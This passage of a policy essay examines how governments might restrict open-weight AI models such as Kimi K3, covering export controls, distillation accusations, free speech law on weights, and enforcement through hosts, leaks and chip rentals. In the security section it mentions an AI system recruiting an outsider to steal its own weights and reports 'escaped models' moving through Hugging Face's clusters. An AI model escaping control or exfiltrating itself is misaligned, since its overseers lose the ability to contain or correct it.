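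Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order sent customers towards open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, advertising access without borders, and a Japanese laboratory promoted a model free of "the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have been building its model before the order, so these examples show how competitors used the order in their marketing, not that it caused them to release the models. Still, the order gave a foreign bank choosing a supplier in July a new reason to prefer weights it could keep.

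### What Washington considered doing about Chinese models

Kimi K3's launch on 16 July made the origin of models the main question. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that officials had considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025, but colleagues who wanted lighter regulation had blocked them all. The first was to add Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The second was a warning from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office. The third was an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The fourth was a set of rules the Commerce Department had drafted under its powers to protect supply chains.

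By July some of the opponents had left the government, and restrictions were gaining support again. Sources told Axios that pressure short of a ban was more likely, including rules on what the government buys. The effects of these measures would vary widely among users of Kimi K3.

| Measure | American business using a US host | American business running its own copy | Criminal with a copy abroad |
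|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | May avoid the model for legal safety | May avoid the model for legal safety | No effect |
| Official warning | May switch models | May switch models | No effect |
| Liability for hosts | Pays more or loses access | No direct effect | No effect |
| Supply-chain rule against hosting | Loses access | Depends on the wording | No effect |
| Federal purchasing rule | Affected if it sells to the government | Affected if it sells to the government | No effect |

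Putting a laboratory on the Entity List would probably not stop Americans from using weights that anyone can download, although Axios writes that it would effectively cut off American access to the laboratory's models. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), but downloading weights means receiving them from the company. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is already on the list, yet Hugging Face ran its GLM-5.2 model during Hugging Face's July emergency, and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models. A listing would hurt Moonshot mainly by making American chips harder to get.

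Trade politics has also limited the list's use. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025, but by June 2026 the Commerce Department had not added them. The Straits Times' sources say the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

The Commerce Department could do much more with its supply-chain powers. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that it could forbid American companies to host Chinese models or to send requests to services in China. The department has set two precedents. In 2024 it banned the products of a single company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category, Chinese and Russian technology for connected cars. A rule modeled on the Kaspersky ban would name Moonshot,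 while one modeled on the car ban could cover any Chinese model that fails certain tests.

A former State Department official writing in Just Security prefers publishing test results before any ban, because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

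In November the Republican chairs of the two House committees that had investigated American companies' use of Chinese models called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. They did not recommend forbidding ordinary businesses to use Kimi K3.

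### The distillation accusations

American officials also objected to how Moonshot had built Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the company of running a sophisticated internal platform to distill American models and hiding what it was doing. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Kratsios also said Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest chips and used additional computing power in Thailand. BIS opened an investigation into how Chinese companies get restricted chips.

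Kratsios defended open models in the same statement and called ordinary distillation vital to them. He objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* suggests that this distinction could let the government punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that copied models this way.

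China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a statement translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry said that the American claims had no evidence behind them and that the interval between the American and Chinese releases was too short for copying to explain the results. It also said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, but offered no evidence for this.

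The dates give the ministry some support on Fable 5. The public could use that model from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had only about 18 days of public access before launching Kimi K3. That could be enough time to collect training examples for the last stage of post-training, but hardly enough to build a model around them. But Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models for much longer. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and has no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

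Even if the distillation accusation is true, it has little to do with whether Kimi K3's weights are dangerous, since an honestly trained model can help a hacker just as much. Sanctions for distillation might protect American developers' investment and discourage further attempts, but they would do nothing about the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation.

### Whom a ban would protect

Most of the evidence supports Amodei's objection that a ban on American businesses using Chinese weights would miss the people who want to carry out attacks. None of the measures in the table above affects a criminal with a copy abroad. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn used a tool running on a DeepSeek model, and an American purchasing rule would have made no difference. A hosting ban would inconvenience criminals who rely on American hosts, but those hosts can already close their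 accounts.

One reason Uren gives for not banning foreign open-weight models outright is that a ban would also take tools away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

But supporters of restrictions often worry that Chinese models will harm the businesses that use them, and Amodei's objection doesn't address this. A model might write insecure code, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, or repeat Beijing's account of history to customers. Just Security reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. Here lawful users are the ones at risk, so a rule that only they obey can still protect them.

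That argument supports narrow rules better than a general ban, because an insecure program can do more harm in a power station than in a restaurant's booking system. The House chairs' focus on government contractors and sensitive infrastructure reflects this, although Just Security points out that code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor. Nationality is only a rough guide to these faults. Any model can contain a backdoor, and an American company that fine-tunes a Chinese model may remove some problems and keep others. Testing whether a model writes insecure code would identify the danger more directly than checking where its developer is based.

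Controls on computing are more likely than bans on foreign models to affect what criminals can download, because they take effect before the weights exist. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported in late November that new American limits on some advanced computing outside China might delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November to 2027. If that forecast is right, a control on chips will have given defenders more time than any of the proposals to stop Americans using Chinese models.

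### China's own choice

Unlike the US government, the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. In July, Uren cited early reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models.

A week earlier, on 17 July, Xi Jinping had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers read too much into that line when they concluded that China had settled on open releases. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by calling for better protection against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

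China has good reasons to keep publishing open models. They win goodwill and customers abroad, and they let companies short of chips reach users they couldn't serve themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests seems more likely to do so. Uren expects Beijing to lose patience with open releases fairly soon, because people can strip the safeguards from Chinese models and use the models against anyone.

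On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The list is still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

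The Chinese draft does not restrict hosted access, whereas the American order of 12 June applied export controls to it. Both systems exempt what is already public, so neither would restrict Kimi K3's existing weights. The exemption doesn't automatically cover the next model, because its weights are not public until the developer posts them. If the final rules treat that first posting as an export, Beijing will be able to review new Chinese weights before anyone abroad can download them. The effect of that review will depend on how easily developers can get the simplified licence.

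## Free speech law and the publication of weights in the United States

An American version of that review would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If publishing weights is speech, requiring developers to get permission first is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unlawful. The government can require a licence, much as it does for selling a new drug, if publishing weights is more like shipping a machine.

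Courts have rarely let the government stop a publication on security grounds. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to keep The New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, interpret that case to mean that the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

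In 1979, at the government's request, a federal district court ordered The Progressive, a magazine, not to publish an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, so no higher court ruled on the order. The government could likewise drop a case against an American AI developer if a foreign laboratory published comparable weights first.

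### The encryption cases

The slogan "code is speech" goes back to the 1990s, when the government controlled exports of strong encryption much as it controlled weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining the method. The State Department refused permission for both, and Bernstein sued. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts what followed.

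The district court held that the paper and the code were both speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed about the source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and that code doesn't lose protection just because a computer can run it. But the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew its opinion. Before the rehearing, the government settled and let Bernstein post Snuffle. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, the most famous ruling that code is speech, therefore has no legal force, although other courts have cited its reasoning.

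Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case over encryption programs he wanted to post on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The government had just loosened its encryption rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were lawful.

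The ruling most useful to a regulator is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and only incidentally affected expression.

*The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) describes a later dispute over files for 3D-printing guns. The State Department ordered Cody Wilson, who had made the first 3D-printed gun, to take the files down. The Fifth Circuit left the restriction in place while the case went on, over a dissent that relied on *Corley*.

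Each of these precedents binds only the federal courts in its own region. *Corley* applies in New York, where Hugging Face has its headquarters, and *Junger* applies in Ohio. OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, where the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion would have applied. None of the cases concerned anything like a trained model.

### Text for people, numbers for machines

Bernstein's case was about source code, which programmers write in a language that other people can read. Weights look more like object code, the ones and zeros that a program called a compiler produces from source code for a processor to carry out.

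The difference exists even in the tiny model that estimates house prices. Anyone who knows arithmetic can understand the formula "price = floor area × 2,000 + 50,000", but the weights are only the numbers 2,000 and 50,000. A reader who also has the formula can work out that each square metre adds 2,000 to the estimate. Nobody can interpret Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights this way. Reading them at one per second would take about 89,000 years, and the reader would learn almost nothing.

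Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, as do Mark and Scher. Mark and Scher write as if the Ninth Circuit had refused to protect object code, whereas Rozenshtein notes that the court expressly left the question open. The comparison is still sensible, but it gives the government less legal support than Mark and Scher suggest.

Some expect courts to protect the code that trains and runs a model, since engineers write, read and discuss it. If that is right, a law could restrict the weights file more easily than the code and settings used to produce it. A laboratory that published its training code and settings but withheld its weights would then have a strong claim to protection.

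### The argument that weights are not speech

In comments to NTIA, the digital rights group CDT (2024) said the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. CDT and Mozilla led a joint comment that cited the encryption cases, and Rozenshtein replied to it.

Rozenshtein starts from the premise that the First Amendment protects code when people use it to communicate with each other. The law needs a limit like this because nearly everything conveys information about itself. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over, but that doesn't make distributing padlocks a form of speech.

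He then has to show that weights aren't communication of this kind, and he gives two reasons with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. A training program sets the weights, so no person writes them, and no person can read them. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. A developer who posts weights therefore isn't conveying a particular message that the people downloading them are likely to understand, which is roughly what the Supreme Court requires to treat an act as speech. On this argument, the government may restrict the file because of what it enables people to do. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classifies spreading weights as conduct.

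Scientific data is also unreadable in raw form, but Rozenshtein argues that weights differ from it because people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and seldom as a description of the world.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A developer who posts weights to protest AI regulation is expressing a message, though the government could still win if its reasons had nothing to do with that message. Users may also have a right to run a model, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is not speech. But most people use models through a service, so they don't need the weights.

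Scientists may have a better free speech claim than either. A scientist who posts a small model so that colleagues can study its internals is doing something close to what Bernstein wanted to do. But a limit on the most capable models would rarely affect that scientist.

### The argument for strict scrutiny

The lawyer Michel Paradis disagrees with all this and argues his case in four steps in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024).

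1. The text used to train a language model is speech.
2. People choose and weight that text, and such editorial choices are also speech.
3. Training encodes the text and the choices in the weights, and encoding speech does not end its protection.
4. A rule on making or distributing the weights therefore restricts speech directly, and must pass the strictest ordinary test that courts apply.

For the second step, Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. The majority said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and the Chinese authorities check training data because it shapes what a model tells people.

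The third step is the weak one. Paradis points out that a CD is also unreadable without a machine, yet nobody doubts that the music on it is protected. But a CD player plays the song the musicians recorded, while a language model gives answers that neither the writers of its training text nor its developer chose. Paradis concedes that models abstract from their source much more than a recording does, but replies that the Supreme Court has never required speech to carry a distinct or even intelligible idea, and that it protects instrumental music, for example. That is a fair reading of the cases, but a composer chooses the notes, and nobody at Moonshot chose the individual weights of Kimi K3.

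The two sides also disagree about which parts of an AI system should get the most protection. Paradis would protect the weights more than the algorithms, because courts usually treat instructions as partly conduct. Rozenshtein would protect readable code but not the weights. A court that followed Paradis would give the most protection to the weights, which are the part an attacker most needs.

Paradis limits the claim to language models. A model trained on viral genomes would get only whatever protection scientific data gets, so even if courts fully accepted the claim, the government could restrict some of the models that worry biologists most more easily than it could restrict language models.

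Rozenshtein's side has the better argument about rules based on a model's dangerous abilities, but Paradis is more convincing about laws aimed at a model's opinions. The two sides are closer on such laws than they appear, since Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

### Speech through the model's answers

A developer who concedes that weights are not speech could still object that the law restricts the model's outputs. Salib (2024) argues that these outputs are not protected speech because they don't express the views of the model's creator or user. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect outputs as speech that people produce with a tool, much as courts protect money spent to amplify a political message.

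The right to receive information may matter more than the right to publish it. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026) relies partly on this right and argues that most current proposals to regulate AI would fail strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' access even to foreign propaganda. If weights are speech, an American who wants to download Kimi K3 might have a claim against a ban on Chinese models, even though Moonshot, which publishes from Beijing, might have none.

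### One licence under four tests

Suppose Congress required a licence to publish the weights of any model that gives people with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known pandemic virus. Testers would remove the model's refusals before measuring how much it helps. The developer could still offer a hosted version without a licence.

How easily the law survives depends on which test a court applies.

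| Test | When a court might use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Publishing weights is not speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Weights are partly speech, and the law targets what they do | An important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and no more restriction than that purpose needs |
| Strict scrutiny | Weights are speech, and the law singles out a subject | A compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored rule |
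| Classic prior restraint | The court sees a refusal as a plain ban on publication | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

The licence would easily pass the rational basis test. Preventing an epidemic is a legitimate purpose, and the law needs only a reasonable connection to it.

A licensing requirement for releasing weights would probably pass intermediate scrutiny too. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein reached that conclusion about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of frontier models to certify that their models could not do certain extremely dangerous things, or to take precautions that a developer of open weights probably couldn't take. The Supreme Court has accepted purposes as modest as preserving access to broadcast television, so preventing mass casualties should qualify. A developer refused a licence could also still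 host the model, publish papers about it, or release a version trained without the hazardous biology data. The requirement could still fail if officials rejected applications unread or set a standard that no model could meet.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder for the law to survive. A court might apply it because the law singles out one subject, biological weapons, and tests the model by what it writes about that subject. The law's purpose would be compelling enough. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, because any support might help them commit violence.

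The developer's best argument would be that the rule is poorly tailored. It could say the rule restricts too much speech by blocking a model that is also good at law, medicine and programming because of what it knows about viruses. It could also say the rule restricts too little to serve its purpose, because it stops an American company from publishing a model even if anyone can download a Chinese one that gives the same help. The government would then need evidence of marginal risk. The Supreme Court doesn't demand perfect tailoring, and the government could point out that the developer remains free to publish a filtered version. The licence might survive if tests showed a large gain over every model already public. A small or uncertain gain, like the one in the 2025 laboratory trial, would probably not be enough.

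The law would almost certainly fail the classic test for prior restraints, because evaluating a model before release can show that it could help someone make a virus, but not that publishing it will surely lead to an attack.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing scheme as an administrative prior restraint and judge it more leniently than under the classic prior restraint test. They apply that test mainly to proposals to classify AI research, which would stop scientists from publishing ideas.

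### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

An administrative prior restraint can be lawful if the procedure protects applicants. Mark and Scher list four requirements from cases about film censorship, parade permits and similar licensing: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A content-neutral rule that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech doesn't have to meet these requirements.

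Some proposals for limiting weights would do badly against this list. For instance, the "holistic judgment" in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai would give an official far too much discretion. A published test with a pass mark is safer. A frontier model loses much of its lead within months, so a slow licensing decision could do nearly as much damage as a refusal.

The burden of proof is the most difficult issue. Mark and Scher's licensing model, based partly on US approval of aircraft and drugs, would require companies to demonstrate safety before release. Yet their fourth safeguard would require the government to justify a refusal. These requirements are compatible only if the developer must supply test results and the government must then show that those results reveal a serious danger. Since nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe, who bears the burden could decide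 most applications.

Scher works at MIRI, which wants strong limits on AI, and the paper openly favours restricting dangerous models. MIRI now lists the paper as Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, and describes it as a starting point for later work.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections, without waiting for courts to settle whether weights are speech. According to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, Vagle thinks export control is the only realistic tool the government now has, and that a court fight over it could turn out badly either way. If the government lost, it could not regulate the release of weights in the near term, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law. If it won, it could restrict models with few checks.

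This is good advice for a government that wants its rule to last. The safeguards would make the government somewhat slower and less secretive, but they would help it in court if judges decided that weights are speech. They are worth having even if judges decide otherwise, because an official who must publish a standard and defend each refusal will find it harder to punish a company for its politics.

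That fear is plausible. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that an administration could use its existing powers against a company whose model it considers "too woke", because no specific statute limits those powers and officials need not publish their reasons. The June order against Anthropic concerned hosted models, but it gave the company no published standard to meet. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* urged the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model and Congress to write them into law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government's review framework was still unpublished in October and describes it as licensing in all but name.

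Restrictions on releasing weights also face legal obstacles other than free speech. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme would need a new act of Congress, because the Supreme Court expects an agency to have clear authority from Congress before deciding a question of great economic or political importance. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) also sees only a narrow path for federal rules on open weights after the Court's recent decisions.

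### What the courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. The closest cases concern other parts of AI systems.

In 2025 a federal court hearing a lawsuit against Character Technologies declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbots is protected speech. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the court's reasoning would give the government almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people.

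In March 2026 another federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The developer xAI had argued that the law forced it to speak. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports, Bernal thought the law probably did not violate the First Amendment because it gives customers information about a product. He also warned that xAI might still win, according to Lawfare, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit. A ruling there could affect rules that require developers to publish test results, but it would not necessarily affect a ban on publishing weights.

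Courts will probably not rule directly on whether publishing weights is protected speech until the government stops someone from posting a model. It has not yet done so under the export rules, which do not cover published material, or under the voluntary review.

### Outside the United States

Other countries don't start from the American presumption against licensing speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as public safety, so a European court would mostly ask whether a limit on weights was proportionate. Paradis notes that the EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, while Japan had relied on guidelines when the article appeared in 2024. China requires AI systems to uphold "socialist core values", so a developer there is unlikely to defeat a limit on weights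 with a free speech claim.

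## Keeping weights from spreading: hosting sites, hardware, leaks and borders

Even a limit that the courts accept must be enforced on files that anyone can copy. A government's best hope is to act at chokepoints, the places between the developer's computers and a user's machine where only a few companies handle the weights or the chips that run them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

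### The developer

Enforcement is easiest before publication, because few companies can afford a frontier training run, and those companies have offices, bank accounts and staff that a court can reach. A single order that keeps the weights private prevents every later copy.

Even among smaller models, a few developers matter most. In October 2025, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues found only ten families of open-weight video generators with more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face (*Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). One family, Alibaba's Wan, accounted for 62 per cent of the search hits for sexual models on an archive site and on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image and video models.

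A developer's choices before release can also affect misuse for years. Stability AI trained the first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on web pictures that included pornography, then filtered sexual content out of the data for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexual derivatives of the first version on Civitai and 186 of the second. But most of that drop occurred because version 2 was unpopular for every kind of use. The study's ratios imply about 76,000 other derivatives of version 1 and 930 of version 2, so the sexual share fell from about a third to a sixth. The filter was one reason people disliked version 2, and they could keep using version 1.

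After releasing a model, a developer can restrict its use mainly through the licence, but most developers don't. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, which leave little room to forbid particular uses, and only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable-use policy.

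### Leaks and theft

A developer that obeys the law can still lose control of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to a full copy on the forum 4chan. This did not require breaking into Meta, because the company had already sent the weights to many people. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

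In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third organised criminals and disloyal employees. The fourth should withstand most operations by the leading state hackers, and the fifth even the operations those states care about most. RAND thought the top level would take years of further investment to reach.

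*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's general aims, which are to let fewer people access the weights on their own authority and to have everyone else work through restricted interfaces. It also raises the possibility that an AI system acting against its developer's wishes could recruit an outsider to help steal its own weights.

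The size of the file gives the defender some help. The AI Diffusion Rule was concerned with connections fast enough to copy out the weights within six months. For a 1.4-terabyte model, that speed is

1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 710,000 bits per second,

which is slower than early home broadband. A thief limited to that speed would have half a year in which to get caught. But a model a hundredth of the size would get out in under two days, so this protection works best for the largest models.

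Outsiders cannot easily tell how secure the leading laboratories are in late 2026. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had strengthened its defences against criminal groups, but it excluded the most capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders from that claim. Attackers' tools have improved since then. In July, OpenAI's escaped models moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters in a single weekend. No leading laboratory appears to have reported that intruders took the weights of its best model, though a competent spy agency would try to leave no trace.

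How much a theft undermines a limit on release depends on whether the thief publishes the weights. An intelligence service would probably keep them to itself, which would hurt its rivals but not help ordinary criminals. An activist or an extortion gang might post them, making the model open-weight even where the law forbids it. A ban on publication therefore needs storage rules for developers as well as for licensed holders.

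### Hosting sites

Most people get published weights from a hosting site. Hugging Face (2024) describes itself as based in the United States and France, so both governments can give it orders. A site can delete a model's page in minutes, but finding the copies that users upload afterwards is harder.

The best evidence on such removals comes from models used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Many of these are LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a general image model to reproduce one person's appearance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants for making deepfakes, mostly on Civitai. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) found that Civitai seemed to review an upload in advance only if the uploader had labelled it as showing a real person or a minor.

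In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Its card processor cut it off the same month, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Payment firms can put pressure on a site that sells subscriptions, but not on volunteers who share files for free.

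Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Users had begun copying them before the deadline, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A separate website listed the original model behind each new name. Reporters could trace about a tenth of the deleted models to Hugging Face at that point, but volunteers were still uploading, and there may have been other copies elsewhere.

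Hugging Face did little at first. In July 2025 Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that a few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and that one model imitating a teenage-looking actress had been available for almost five months. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models but left the accounts open. A year later, AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the site, and seven produced fake nudes without any attempt to bypass safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

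We can therefore learn little from the episode about what a determined host could achieve. Hugging Face could have banned the accounts that did most of the uploading. It could also have checked uploads against the hashes of the deleted models, which the researchers who tracked Civitai's deletions had listed. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. Even a slight change to the contents does, so catching altered copies requires other methods, which the next section covers.

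The largest count so far is in *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026). Across eight sites, the study found 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. Other sites had mirrored about 41 per cent of these models, and about 12 per cent remained available through an archive site after a ban on the original site. The archive publishes no content policy and mostly stores descriptions and links to files hosted elsewhere. In April 2025, a large number of models appeared there the day after Civitai tightened an earlier rule.

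The study behind these figures defines harm broadly, including adult nudity and copyright infringement as well as abuse. More importantly, the researchers found models by searching sites that still listed them, so they could not count a model that had vanished from every site. The same problem affects *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which found that 63 per cent of the models 4chan users shared through one archive had been deleted at least once but could still be downloaded. Both studies show that removal is often incomplete, but neither measured how many people gave up looking for a removed model.

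Cui and colleagues also found that in early 2026, 56 per cent of the fake sexual images and videos they collected from a 4chan board showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5 per cent in earlier research. Some of the difference arises because an earlier study looked at a site that allowed only celebrities. But newer tools can also work from a single photograph, so the user no longer needs a LoRA of the victim. Banning and deleting LoRAs of particular people, even 50,000 of them, does not affect the general models that these tools use.

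### Mirrors, torrents and private disks

Kimi K3 is much larger than a LoRA, which makes some kinds of copying harder. Downloading it takes only three and a half hours on a one-gigabit line, but someone has to pay for the traffic. If a web host charges five cents a gigabyte, each download of Kimi K3 costs $78 and a thousand cost $78,000, while a download of a 200-megabyte LoRA costs one cent. Volunteers who can keep thousands of LoRAs online may not be able to host one frontier model.

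Peer-to-peer sharing gets round this problem. In a system such as BitTorrent, through which LLaMA spread, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so the users share the cost and there is no central copy to delete. Sending all of Kimi K3 over a 100-megabit home connection takes 31 hours. If each holder passes on one full copy in that time, the number of copies doubles, and one copy becomes about a thousand in 13 days. Real sharing can be faster, because people pass on pieces before they have the whole file, or slower, because many stop sharing once they have what they want.

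A government can act against websites that list restricted weights and prosecute people who share them. Once the weights are on private disks, only a rule on possession applies. Britain now has one for a narrow class of models. According to Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute a generator of child sexual abuse images. The Act covers only tools made for that purpose, not every tool capable of it.

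That test of intention protects ordinary users of image software, but a similar test would not cover Kimi K3, which Moonshot built for general work. A possession offence based on what a model can do would apply to every business and university that had downloaded Kimi K3. Police would also struggle to find the copies. Mai and colleagues point out that signals such as download counts disappear when models move to file-sharing sites and private forums.

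### Chips and the companies that rent them

At 1.4 terabytes, Kimi K3 is far easier to store than to run. A common data-centre accelerator (a chip built for AI work) has 141 gigabytes of memory, and

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9,

so Kimi K3 needs at least ten of them. The full 1.56 terabytes needs twelve. Neither figure includes working memory, which grows with the length of the text the model is handling. Servers usually hold eight such chips, so in practice a user would want two servers. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, those sixteen would cost $480,000.

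Renting is much cheaper. At $4 per chip-hour, sixteen chips cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Vast.ai, a chip-rental marketplace with a commercial interest in promoting rentals, suggests a single server with eight newer chips that have more memory. An attacker could therefore rent chips without having half a million dollars, but would still need a supplier.

That makes the rental companies a possible place to enforce restrictions. They could check the identity of anyone renting sixteen or more large chips, much as banks check new customers, but this wouldn't reveal which model the customer runs. A provider that runs the model itself can more easily find out how it is used. In 2023 OctoML, which generated images for Civitai on its own service, learned that some users were making sexual images of real people and of children. It added a filter and then dropped Civitai as a customer, according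 to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. A company that rents out bare machines would have to inspect customers' files to learn as much, and customers with confidential records, such as hospitals, would have good reason to refuse.

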